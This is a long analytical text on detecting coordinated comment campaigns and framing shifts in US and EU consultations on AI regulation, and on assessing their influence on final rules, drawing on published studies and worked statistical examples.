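Suppose 40% of industry's comments and 10% of individuals' comments use a theme. If industry sends 30% of the comments and individuals send the rest, the theme's overall share is

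0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%

In a later docket, industry sends 60% of the comments:

0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 10% = 28%

The theme has risen by nine percentage points, although neither group changed its words.

The error can also hide a real shift. Suppose that in a third docket, industry's use of the theme rises from 40% to 50% and individuals' use from 10% to 15%, while industry's share of comments falls from 60% to 30%. The overall figure drops from 28% to 25.5%, even though both groups now use the theme more.

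Researchers can divide the overall change into two parts. For each group, they multiply the change in its share of comments by its average use of the theme, then multiply the change in its use by its average share of comments. Only the second part is a framing shift. In the third docket, the changes in share contribute −9.75 points and the changes in use contribute +7.25 points, for a total of −2.5.

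US consultations on AI have drawn very different commenters. In *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*, Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) studied 130 responses to a 2021–22 White House request about technologies such as facial recognition, and compared the mix of commenters with that of the AI Action Plan docket. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) held a consultation on AI accountability in 2023, and its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives a similar breakdown of the comments.

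| | Biometrics, 2021–22 | Accountability, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 130 | Over 1,440 | 10,068 |
| Share from individuals | 10% | About 87% | 93% |
| Industry's share of organisations' comments | 34% | About 48% | 62% |

Industry here means companies and trade associations. The studies may have classified some organisations differently, but that is unlikely to explain a rise in industry's share from 34% to 62%. Leaving out individuals does not solve the problem. If industry used a theme in 40% of its comments and other organisations used it in 10%, the theme's share among organisations would have risen from about 20% in the biometrics docket to 29% in the Action Plan docket, even if neither group changed how often it used the theme.

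Stewart and colleagues suggest that the increase from 13 individuals to 9,313 points to greater awareness of AI and concern about it. That is plausible, but they note that the two requests are not directly comparable, because one concerned a specialised technology and the other covered all AI policy. The artists' template shows that at least some of the later commenters had help with their wording.

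Similar requests can also attract very different numbers of responses. A separate government request, on a strategic plan for AI research, also used the phrase American "dominance", but NITRD posted only 333 responses. The office had said that it would also consider responses to the AI Action Plan request, so organisations that had already commented had less reason to write again. An analysis that treated the 333 responses as a later sample of the same commenters would miss the organisations that didn't.

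Errors in identifying commenters can make the mix of commenters appear to change when it hasn't. Fan and Yao's data on EPA comments lacked organisation names, so they inferred each commenter's type from the record's title. A permissive rule classified 28.6% of comments as coming from organisations, and a stricter rule classified 14.4%. If a study switched rules between early and later dockets, organisations' share would appear to roughly halve or double.

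### Framing across AI dockets

No published study appears to have applied one set of frames to all of these AI consultations while holding the type of commenter constant. The existing studies use different methods, so they describe each docket separately and don't measure a trend across them.

For the biometrics docket, Stewart and colleagues used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that compares each word with lists of terms for emotions and other categories. It is simpler than a topic model because researchers do not have to infer the categories from the comments. Academics, nonprofits and private citizens used significantly more negative language than companies and trade associations did. Tone did not differ significantly by the kind of biometric technology discussed. The type of commenter therefore seems to have affected tone more than the technology did, which supports analyzing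 each type separately.

The researchers read the comments to find out whom the writers blamed, which the program cannot determine by counting angry words. The villains included government officials who overregulated, companies that ignored the harm they caused, and members of the public who misunderstood the research. Of the 130 comments, 90 favoured a more central role for government in regulation and 40 opposed one.

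Imbue found that individual commenters in the 2023 accountability docket worried most about intellectual property and their own incomes, well ahead of bias, misinformation and uncontrollable AI systems. About 21% described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce. Three-quarters wanted regulation. Two-thirds described harm that AI had done to a group, but only 9% described harm to themselves.

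Copyright was therefore already a leading complaint two years before the AI Action Plan request, under a different president and in answer to different questions. The artists' template is unlikely to have created the complaint in 2025, although it may have spread one way of expressing it. Imbue's figures do not show whether the complaint became more common, because its yes-or-no questions and IFP's topic labels measure different things.

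A theme can move between consultations. NTIA, for example, received many comments on copyright but largely left the subject out of its report, partly because the US Copyright Office was already studying it. If commenters then took their copyright complaints to that office, a decline in the copyright theme at NTIA would reflect a change of venue rather than a loss of interest.

### Frames in telecommunications and environmental comments

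In larger studies outside AI, frames depend strongly on the commenter. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to assign one main frame to each claim in a dataset that includes comments to the FCC and the EPA. The table covers five of the frames and gives the percentage of each group's claims assigned to each one.

| Commenter | Economic | Legal | Environmental | Public health | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
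| Industry | 63.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Law firms | 12.8 | 67.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Labour unions | 30.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 38.9 |
| Advocacy groups | 10.0 | 8.6 | 43.9 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Individuals | 7.1 | 4.7 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 1.4 |

These differences make the composition error larger than in the invented example. If industry's share of claims rose from 30% to 60% in a docket where individuals made all the other claims, the economic frame's share would rise from about 24% to 41%, even if each group's percentages stayed as they are in the table.

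The categories are broad, and some are closer to subjects than to frames. A rule about river pollution will attract environmental claims from almost everyone. To account for this, Spangher and colleagues compared groups within the same docket, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups use frames in the same proportions. The average was 0.18 within dockets and 0.42 across dockets. They concluded that roughly half the divergence reflects real differences in perspective rather than differences in which rules people comment on.

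That estimate may be too high, because the comparison included groups with as few as five claims in a docket. Suppose two groups both use economic frames 60% of the time and legal frames the rest. By chance, one group's five claims could include four economic ones and the other's only two. Their divergence would then be 0.12 bits, even though their underlying habits are identical.

Spangher and colleagues also treat the results as support for the theory that industry and law firms dominate rulemaking through information capture. The table shows that these groups concentrate on the economic and legal arguments that agencies must address. But it does not measure whether those frames gave the groups control over decisions, or whether the volume of material drove other participants away.

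The published table has no category for international competition, so it could not show how often commenters on AI rules invoke China. It also combines all agencies and years. No study appears to have tracked frames across successive FCC or EPA dockets while holding commenter type constant, though the FCC's 2014 and 2017 net neutrality proceedings would suit such a comparison.

### When a shared frame suggests an organiser

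Commenters often adopt the language of the agency requesting comments. The 2023 request sought ways to assure people that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA, 2023). The 2025 request, as NITRD describes it, sought ways to enhance "America's AI dominance" and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A company could have made the same proposal in both years, presenting it as a way to build trust in 2023 and to beat China in 2025. This would be a real framing shift, because the same company changed how it described the problem, but it could happen without anyone organising it.

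The agency's questions can also raise a theme's share directly. NTIA reports that over 90% of organisations mentioned the importance of privacy and data protection. Its request used a definition of trustworthy AI that included privacy, so the figure reflects both the organisations' concerns and the agency's questions.

A change of government has a similar effect. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals in terms of national security, and OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages, according to Tech Brew. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) observed that common themes in companies' submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position. OpenAI's comment agreed with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for". Companies that want something from an official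 have a reason to use that official's language, whether or not they have spoken to one another.

To tell whether a company has changed its view or is adapting its argument to its audience, researchers can compare its comment with what it published for other readers in the same month. If it wrote about China only to the White House, it was probably adapting its argument. To account for framing shifts caused by the news, they can compare comments with wider public discussion. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), for example, used topic models to track how common various frames were in public discussion of AI over time.

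Chatbots can also change how comments are framed. In tests by Spangher and colleagues, only 6% of the claims that language models wrote concerned safety, compared with about three-quarters of labour unions' claims on the same set of rules. If union members began drafting their comments with chatbots, safety might become less prominent even if the members' concerns stayed the same.

Timing can help to distinguish an organiser from these other causes. A new notice or a news event should affect similar organisations at about the same time. A private briefing should affect mainly those who received it, and only after they did. Suppose an association sends its members a memo recommending the China frame. Members' use of the frame rises from 10% in an earlier docket to 45%, while use among similar organisations outside the association rises from 12% to 20%. The excess change is

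(45 − 10) − (20 − 12) = 27 percentage points

The comparison is convincing only if members and non-members were following similar trends before the memo. Checking this would require several earlier dockets, because an organisation usually comments only once per docket. If members had already used the frame before they received the memo, that would count against the memo as the cause. If members' comments repeated an unusual combination of ideas that first appeared in the memo, such as a link between copyright, China and rural hospitals, that would be stronger evidence of the memo's influence than the China frame alone.

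These tests need reliable dates, but NITRD's index of the AI Action Plan responses doesn't show when each document arrived. Researchers can use the dates on letters that have them, but the consultation lasted little more than five weeks, and many organisations will have finished just before the deadline. For example, the comments of the Copyright Alliance and the Digital Media Licensing Association are dated one day apart, but this means little because the later one is dated the last day to respond.

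## Campaigns and shared positions in EU consultations on AI

US agencies mostly receive free text in English. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also asks multiple-choice questions and accepts replies in any official EU language. Multiple-choice answers can reveal a campaign across languages because they can be compared without translation. Free text is harder to compare, because if an association's members translate its letter before filing it, the copies may have no words in common.

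### How the Commission collects views

The European Commission gathers most responses through its Have Your Say website. Its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for staff, distinguishes feedback from consultation. In a call for evidence, the Commission publishes a short document about a planned initiative and invites general feedback on it. In a public consultation, it asks specific questions in a questionnaire of at most ten pages. The two often run together for 12 weeks, while a call for evidence alone stays open for four weeks. The Commission also invites feedback on legislative proposals after adopting them, and on drafts of the detailed rules that put a law into effect.

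AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe, published its completed copy of the Commission's 2020 questionnaire on AI. The form had questions with fixed answers, boxes for free text and a button for uploading a longer paper. Respondents could write in 23 languages.

The Commission must publish a factual summary of the replies, usually within eight weeks, and later a synopsis report on how far it took the views into account, but it does not have to translate replies or answer them individually. A US agency does not have to explain how far it took responses to an RFI into account.

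| | US docket | EU consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reply | Free text and attachments | The same, plus closed questions if there is a questionnaire |
| Language | Mostly English | Any official EU language |
| Type of respondent | Often missing or inferred | Declared by the respondent |
| Records of ties | Lobbying registrations, tax returns | Transparency Register entries |
| Copies of a letter | Practice varies by agency | Staff should separate campaigns and report their size |

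Respondents declare their own type, so researchers do not have to guess who is an individual and who is a company. This helps them avoid the composition error. But people can choose the wrong type, and the toolbox warns of individuals who claim to represent a national government.

Organisations can also give their number in the Transparency Register, the EU's database of lobbying organisations. The number leads to an entry on the organisation's finances, structure and board. Russetti points out in *Campaigns and Consultations*, a blog post for the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), that these entries are self-reported and that not every association has to register. A missing number is therefore poor evidence that an organisation is hiding something.

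### The Commission's test for campaigns

Under the toolbox's rule of thumb, ten or more responses with identical answers to all the closed questions count as a campaign. Staff should make an exception if ten very different respondents happen to give the same answers to a short questionnaire with 10,000 replies. For open questions, there is no numerical threshold. Staff look for text that is "the same or almost the same" and can use the Commission's software, CODA, to find it.

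The toolbox recommends examining closed and open answers separately, because a program that looked for exact matches across the whole form would miss a copied set of answers if one text box contained a typing error. Staff should also search the web and social media while the consultation is open, because organisers may later remove their instructions to supporters.

Once staff find a campaign, they should analyse its replies separately and report how many people supported it and what they wanted. The EPA's sample letters and tallies serve the same purpose.

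The threshold of ten works better for some questionnaires than others. Suppose 1,216 people answer 12 questions about the importance of various safeguards, and each person independently chooses "very important" 70% of the time. The probability of giving that answer to all 12 is

0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

About 17 people would therefore submit identical forms without any campaign. With 40 questions, the chance that anyone would choose the top answer every time is less than one in a thousand. But someone who wants one safeguard probably wants others, so real answers are not independent, and chance matches are more common than calculated here. Twelve forms that all skip the same question and choose the same unusual answer to another are better evidence of a campaign than 12 forms with the top box ticked throughout.

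The rule can also miss campaigns. Russetti's post examines 12 online campaigns and sorts them by how much they ask of supporters. Some provide completed questionnaires to copy, which the rule should catch. Others collect signatures on a petition. The hardest campaigns to identify are those that explain the issue, suggest points to make and ask supporters to use their own words. Pesticide Action Network Europe, for example, suggested ten points for one open question and advised readers to rephrase them.

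The share of responses that come from campaigns can vary widely between consultations. A 2020 consultation on sustainable corporate governance drew 472,066 responses, all but 855 of them from campaigns. Another, on the EU's digital COVID certificate, drew about 385,000, of which only 218 counted as campaign replies. The rest were overwhelmingly negative, and Russetti suggests that people had coordinated on social media, where several accounts shared the link and criticised the certificate. That is possible, but a shared link only explains how people found the form. Showing that their replies had a common source would require finding the posts' arguments or wording in them.

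After the corporate governance consultation, a campaign organiser complained that the Commission had barely reported the campaigns' contributions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had followed its guidelines but that its "minimal reporting" did not fit the spirit of the EU treaty. EIPA's *Campaigns and Consultations*, an earlier post in the same series, says that the factual summary covers "unique" replies and the synopsis report covers campaigns. Under the 2023 toolbox, campaigns should appear in both.

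### The 2020 White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI and took comments until 14 June. This led to the AI Act in 2024. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item on the legal website eucrim, reports more than 1,250 contributions, while Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, counted 1,216. The larger figure may include papers submitted outside the online form.

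Tallberg and colleagues wanted to know whether businesses favoured weaker regulation than other organisations did. They removed 460 responses that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of these.

The researchers then used the closed questions to calculate two scores from 1 to 5. The first was the average of six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination and threats to safety. The second was the average of six answers about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. They used linear regression to estimate the average scores for each type of organisation.

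| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institution | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, such as unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted less demanding rules, but they still rated most of the requirements as important. The gap between businesses and others was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The expected concern score for a business was about 4.1 in a country at the bottom of the researchers' index and 3.8 in one at the top. There was weak evidence that technology firms were somewhat less concerned than other businesses, but the two groups did not differ significantly on regulation.

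Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences rather than coordination, but their results help in choosing a baseline for detecting it. NGOs averaged 4.72 out of 5 on mandatory requirements, so many pairs of NGOs must have given nearly identical answers. Because preferences differed between countries, researchers should compare a German company, for example, with companies in countries that have similar AI industries. They should also add back the 460 responses without an identified respondent, since some could have come from a campaign.

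In a separate study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) analysed 408 position papers and 6,667 free-text answers to 18 open questions. Analysts read each position paper, filled in a standard form and recorded up to three main arguments. Because they stopped at three, the study gives its counts as minimums.

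In at least 74 of the papers (18%), respondents criticised the definition of "high-risk" AI as unclear or in need of improvement. Every type of respondent made this complaint, but they disagreed about the definition of AI itself. At least 24 business respondents found it too broad and five too narrow, while at least eight NGOs found it too narrow and four too broad.

Businesses did not always agree. At least 11 business associations doubted the value of a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, while most of the large companies that mentioned it, at least four, tended to support it. This is weak evidence that associations and large companies were not all using the same talking points. But the study did not match companies to their associations, so it cannot show whether any association contradicted its own members.

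Renda and colleagues discarded duplicate documents, but they describe no test for campaigns. Their categories also could not distinguish a campaign from independent agreement. If 20 associations had copied the same paragraph about high-risk AI, the study would have recorded 20 organisations with the same argument, as if each had reached it independently.

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) grouped the White Paper submissions by the beliefs they expressed. The groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. This is compatible with the differences Tallberg and colleagues found, because two types of organisation can differ on average while many of their members agree. Lake uses the groups to describe opinion and explicitly does not assume that the organisations in them acted together.

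No published study appears to have tested the White Paper consultation, or any other EU consultation on AI, for coordination, although the data for such a test exist. The European Commission offers the full consultation feedback for download, and Renda and colleagues supplied spreadsheets with the complete free-text answers.

### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and invited feedback on the text. In *Mining EU consultations through AI*, Di Porto, Fantozzi and colleagues (2024) used word frequencies and a language model to group 830 responses on the AI Act and two laws on online platforms. They concluded that such tools can represent the range of opinion better, and urged the Commission to adopt a consistent method and describe it in the toolbox. Responses in the same group had similar content but did not necessarily come from a common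 source.

*Analisi di influenza politica tramite tecniche di analisi testuale* (Magrini, 2025), a student thesis at the University of Bologna, uses text analysis to study political influence on the AI Act and three other EU initiatives.

After the Act became law, the Commission consulted on how to apply it. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, summarised answers to 88 questions about the Act's banned practices and its definition of an AI system. Industry organisations and companies that supply or use AI made up 47.2% of respondents, and citizens 5.74%. Respondents were mainly organisations, unlike in the US AI Action Plan docket, so form letters from the public may matter less in such technical consultations than positions that organisations share. A further consultation, on high-risk systems, closed in July 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

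In September 2025 the Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The call built on three earlier ones, including one on AI use in industry, which together received 718 responses (Euronews, 2025). Businesses wanted fewer burdens, while many civil society groups feared that simplification would weaken protections.

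EDRi (2025), a network of more than 60 digital rights groups, disclosed that its office wrote its submission, drawing on the network's work. It thanks six groups, including Access Now and epicenter.works, for particular contributions, and also thanks AlgorithmWatch, a partner outside the network. If these groups also filed their own responses, any passages they shared with EDRi's submission would reflect coordination that EDRi had disclosed.

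Two other submissions to the same consultation agree without such a link. WITNESS's *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) "carefully advises against" changes to the AI Act that might delay it. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) demands that the Commission reject "out of hand" calls to "stop the clock" on the Act. A program that matched submissions by what they request would correctly pair the two. But opposing delay was an obvious position for a human rights group in late 2025, and their different tones give no reason to suspect a common draft.

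WITNESS also mentions the consultation and drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. As with an agency's notice, researchers would have to remove the draft code's wording from submissions before comparing them.

The Commission followed the Omnibus with a "digital fitness check" of its technology laws. By March 2026 the check had drawn just under 200 submissions, over 60% of them from industry, and many organisations raised the same laws and problems as before, according to IAPP (2026). Researchers who combine the two consultations need to exclude matches between an organisation and its own earlier text to avoid mistaking repetition for coordination.

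### A test of method on consumer law

The most detailed recent text analysis of an EU consultation concerns consumer law rather than AI rules. Bertaglia and colleagues studied 4,322 of the 4,325 responses to the Commission's 2025 call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on practices such as manipulative website design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. About 94% were short texts typed into the web form, and the rest included longer attachments.

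The program sends the web-form texts directly to a language model. It first converts the attachments to text, removes lines that recur on more than 60% of a document's pages, and splits the rest into paragraphs. Each paragraph gets a score:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The model normally reads only paragraphs that score at least 0.50, though a backup rule admits others so that short documents are not left out. It then lists the topics in each text and must include at least one exact quotation per topic. It can use seven categories that the researchers took from the planned law, or add a new one.

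The model produced 15,368 topic annotations and 20,951 quotations. When the researchers compared the quotations with the original texts, allowing for small differences, 99.1% matched. The other 190 or so may be invented or miscopied. The researchers did not check whether the model assigned the quotations to the right topics, which they leave for future work.

About 11% of the annotations fell outside the seven categories. Because the model processed each passage separately, it produced different labels for the same idea, such as "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure". The researchers merged 1,458 new labels into 224 topics, partly by hand. The topics included age verification, payment companies' power over what people can buy, and whether customers really own digital products.

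Such themes are good leads for finding a campaign, because the Commission's own document does not explain them. They could also come from a news story or an experience that many people shared. One quotation on the project's public dashboard names Stop Killing Games, an initiative that wants publishers to keep video games playable after closing the servers. This shows that at least one respondent knew of the initiative, but not that it supplied anyone's wording.

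Bertaglia and colleagues did not measure duplicates or campaigns, so their topic counts do not distinguish 300 people who wrote about digital ownership independently from 300 who pasted the same paragraph. The code and processed data are public, so other researchers could run near-duplicate detection on the original texts and compare the results with posts by Stop Killing Games and similar groups.

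They should not run it only on the text the model saw, because the program deletes repeated headers, which can identify the source of a letter, as they did in the payday-lending docket. The digit penalty can also exclude paragraphs full of article numbers and cost estimates, which are especially useful for matching letters across languages.

### One letter in several languages

Suppose a European association of small software firms writes a 12-paragraph letter in English against a new duty for AI developers. Its German, French and Polish members each translate the letter, add a paragraph about their country and file it under their own name.

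One sentence in the original reads, "Small firms need clear rules before the obligations apply." The German version reads, "Kleine Unternehmen brauchen klare Regeln, bevor die Pflichten gelten." The two sentences share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

Researchers could translate everything into English first. The German sentence might come back as "Small companies need clear rules before the duties apply." Each English sentence has seven three-word shingles, and they share three, which gives

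3 / (7 + 7 − 3) = 0.27

In a MinHash search with 20 bands of 5 numbers, a pair with this score has about a 3% chance of being selected for closer comparison. Translation recovers the meaning but not the exact words that phrase matching needs.

Multilingual embeddings avoid this problem. Developers train an embedding model on many pairs of translated sentences so that it gives both versions similar vectors. The German and English sentences should then lie close together even though they share no words. But letters from unconnected associations that want the same thing will also lie close together.

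Suppose the German and Polish letters have a cosine similarity of 0.91, while letters from unconnected German and Polish business associations average 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The score of 0.91 is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of unconnected pairs would score that high by chance. Comparing every pair in a consultation with 505 organisations, the size of Tallberg and colleagues' sample, would then produce about 1,300 false alarms.

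Comparing the letters paragraph by paragraph gives stronger evidence. Letters from two unconnected associations might have four similar paragraphs out of 12, scattered through the text. Translations of one letter should have 11 or 12, nearly all in the same order. The extra national paragraph would have no match, but this would barely affect the result. Matching order is weaker evidence if both letters follow the order of the Commission's document.

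Translation also leaves some details unchanged, such as article numbers, cost figures, web links and the names of companies used as examples. A program can find these details, including any shared mistakes, without translating the text.

Researchers need a separate baseline for each pair of languages. Embedding models often place texts in the same language closer together, so two unconnected German letters could score as more similar than a German letter and its Polish translation. The models also tend to work less well in languages with little training text, such as Maltese. The Commission publishes its calls for evidence in all EU languages, so researchers can use these translations to check which matches a model misses. They can use letters from associations on opposite sides to check how often it wrongly matches texts.

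Translated letters would be much easier to find if the association also sent its members suggested answers to a questionnaire. Anti-Slavery International ran a campaign of this kind on corporate governance with partners in more than 20 countries. Supporters who copied its prefilled questionnaire would have ticked the same boxes whatever language they spoke. The Digital Omnibus call had no questionnaire, so researchers would have to rely on the text of the letters.

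A match would still need confirmation from membership lists, Transparency Register entries or the associations themselves. If the members don't name their association, officials who read only the German and Polish versions could easily mistake them for independent evidence that firms in both countries face the same problem.

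## From detected coordination to influence on a rule

Suppose 40 organisations file very similar comments against a proposed licensing rule for AI developers, and the agency then drops the licensing requirement. The claim that a hidden campaign caused the change depends on five premises, and the comments can support only some of them.

| Premise | Strongest objection | Evidence that could meet it | Is the comments' text enough? |
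|---|---|---|---|
| The comments are more alike than chance and a common prompt explain | The organisations have the same interests and answered the same questions | A baseline of similar organisations, with the agency's wording removed | Often |
| A common source produced the likeness | The likeness comes from the law, the news or well-known court cases | Long copied passages, shared mistakes, file metadata, drafts | Sometimes |
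| The source hid its role or interest | It disclosed its role somewhere else | Contracts, payment records, membership lists | No |
| The agency relied on the comments | It answered them only because the law required a reply | Internal memos, successive drafts, testimony from staff | Rarely |
| The rule would otherwise have been different | Officials had already decided, or someone else persuaded them | Dated drafts, meeting records, comparisons with similar provisions | No |

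The news story depends on all five premises being true. If an investigator considers each premise 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Concealment is necessary for deception but not for influence. An association could put its logo on all 40 comments and still persuade the agency. Leaving concealment out of the calculation, with the other figures unchanged, raises the probability to about 41%. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, by contrast, investigators established that the broadband industry had hidden its role, but nobody has shown that its comments changed a vote.

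Long copied passages can show that comments have a common source without identifying it, as with the paragraphs that the Copyright Alliance and the Digital Media Licensing Association share. Text is even less useful for proving that someone hid their involvement, because a letter that names no sponsor may come from a campaign that its organiser announced publicly.

### Citations, replies and borrowed wording

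When a US agency adopts a rule, it publishes the binding text with a preamble that explains the rule and describes and answers comments. A reply in the preamble does not by itself show that the agency relied on a comment, because the agency must answer significant comments even when it rejects them. The preamble is still a natural place to look for reliance.

In *Hearing, not heeding*, Love (2026) separated preambles from binding text in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response. Agencies regularly cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they want.

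This is a good reason not to treat a citation as evidence of influence. But it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cited comments had no effect, because a comment that supports a proposal may ask for no change. Such a comment could help an agency resist pressure from opponents, and comparing the proposed and final text wouldn't reveal that.

Agencies also reply to mass campaigns. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016, according to a summary published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. They compared 720 mass campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had submitted themselves. For each, they checked the EPA's response documents and compared the changes requested with the changes made. The comparison covered five aspects of a rule: who it regulates, which substances it covers, its outcomes, its deadlines, and its monitoring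 and reporting standards.

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average references in the EPA's responses | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA was about equally likely to acknowledge campaigns and organisations' own comments, but organisations got what they wanted more often. That does not prove their comments were more persuasive. Campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, which may be easier to grant. The organisations' comments were also often longer and more technical, while campaign letters averaged 223 words. The EPA advises commenters that information supporting an argument is more likely to inform its decisions than a statement of support or disagreement.

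According to the summary, campaigns do not cause substantive changes. The figures fit that conclusion but do not rule out a small effect. Eighteen of the 21 rules changed in several directions at once, so a request could match one of the changes by chance.

Borrowed wording is better evidence that an agency relied on a comment than a citation is. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to compare comments with matching provisions in final rules. Among comments matched to provisions that agencies had modified, agencies directly used wording from 10.8% and addressed a point from another 11.8% in their own words. For provisions that agencies had added, the figures were 26% and 32%. Reviewers who did not know the model's labels confirmed 80% of the cases of direct borrowing they checked.

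These percentages cover only comments that the program had already selected for resembling the final text, so borrowing is more likely among them than among comments in general, especially for added provisions. Even a real match can have another explanation, since a company may have given officials the same wording in a meeting.

Spangher and colleagues' other figures are closer to Love's. Agencies agreed at least partly with 36% of the comments they answered (25% fully and 11% partly), and Love found a responsive change for about a third of citations. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that agencies reject or merely acknowledge most of the comments they discuss.

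Whether an agency changes a rule also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive. In the 182 rulemakings that Judge-Lord hand-coded for *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, tribal governments and community groups affected by pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the substantive changes they requested.

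### Would the rule have changed anyway?

Rules often change between proposal and final version, so the change a campaign wanted may be one of many. Estimates of how much of a proposal survives vary widely. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* has the lowest of three estimates, and Spangher and colleagues put survival at 57%. In Fan and Yao's EPA data, about 70% of proposed requirements survived unchanged or with light edits.

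The studies cover different rules, but the method of matching old text to new can also greatly affect the results. When Fan and Yao required a surviving provision to stay in the same numbered section, the share they classed as substantially modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%. The EPA often renumbers sections without changing what they require.

Fan and Yao looked for a link between comments and revisions at the level of individual requirements, such as a deadline, an exemption or a duty to report emissions. They extracted 12,243 proposed requirements from 29 EPA rulemakings, used a language model to find comments that addressed each one, and checked what happened to each requirement in the final rule.

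The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others, an odds ratio of about 2.1. But some rulemakings attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the odds ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87. For a requirement that would otherwise have a 51.5% chance of revision, this interval corresponds to a chance between 47% and 75% when five or more commenters address it. The study therefore does not establish whether heavy commenting on a requirement made no difference or a large one.

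Whether comments supported or opposed a requirement made little difference to whether the EPA revised it. The EPA revised 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence that officials don't simply add up preferences, although some requirements had both supporters and opponents and so count in both groups.

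Most revisions concerned requirements that no commenter in the study had addressed. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 requirements, so even if the EPA revised all 684, at least 89% of its revisions were to other requirements. The 89% figure may be too high because the sample included only 1,634 comments recovered from attachments, where organisations often put their detailed arguments. Some requirements that seemed to draw no comment may have been discussed in attachments outside the sample.

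Fan and Yao also showed that text similarity is a poor measure of what a change means. Their program had to separate minor edits from changes that would make a company behave differently, and it agreed with human readers only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.137). Changing "30 days" to "300 days" barely alters a sentence but may greatly change the duty it describes. After two readers corrected the labels for the most discussed requirements, the number labeled as having only minor edits fell from 58 to 15.

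Organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of those 15 requirements, compared with 57 of the 100 that the EPA changed in substance. This seems to count against the theory that organised interests win the most important changes. But the result was inconclusive within individual rulemakings, and it depended on how Fan and Yao identified organisations. Under their stricter rule, organisations were the majority on only four requirements.

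Earlier research found that business had more influence. As Fan and Yao summarise it, a 2006 study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Susan Yackee and David Nelson also found that lobbying coalitions can affect rules. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yackee and others showing that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Fan and Yao, who studied one agency and grouped companies with charities and other organisations.

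### Agreement, capture and private lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies an agency regulates use their position to shape rules in their own favour. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that to show capture, a researcher must first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused the move. By this standard, a match between a rule and a company's comment is not enough to show capture.

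An AI safety rule might exempt small developers after a trade association asked for the exemption. The exemption might be a favour to the industry, good policy because small developers pose less risk, or a result of Congress telling the agency to protect small firms. The association's comment would match the rule in all three cases.

The industry may also have obtained the exemption through a channel other than the comment. Fan and Yao list three: private meetings, lobbying before an agency publishes a proposal, and review by the White House budget office. If the association's lawyers persuade the agency to add the exemption in a meeting and later repeat the proposal in a comment, the final rule will match the comment, and a text comparison will wrongly suggest that the comment caused the change.

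The comparison can also miss real influence. If the lawyers secure the exemption before the agency publishes its proposal, the draft will already include it. The association then files a supportive comment, the text stays the same, and the comparison shows no influence. Wagner and colleagues' figures on industry's early contacts with the EPA suggest that this is a serious problem.

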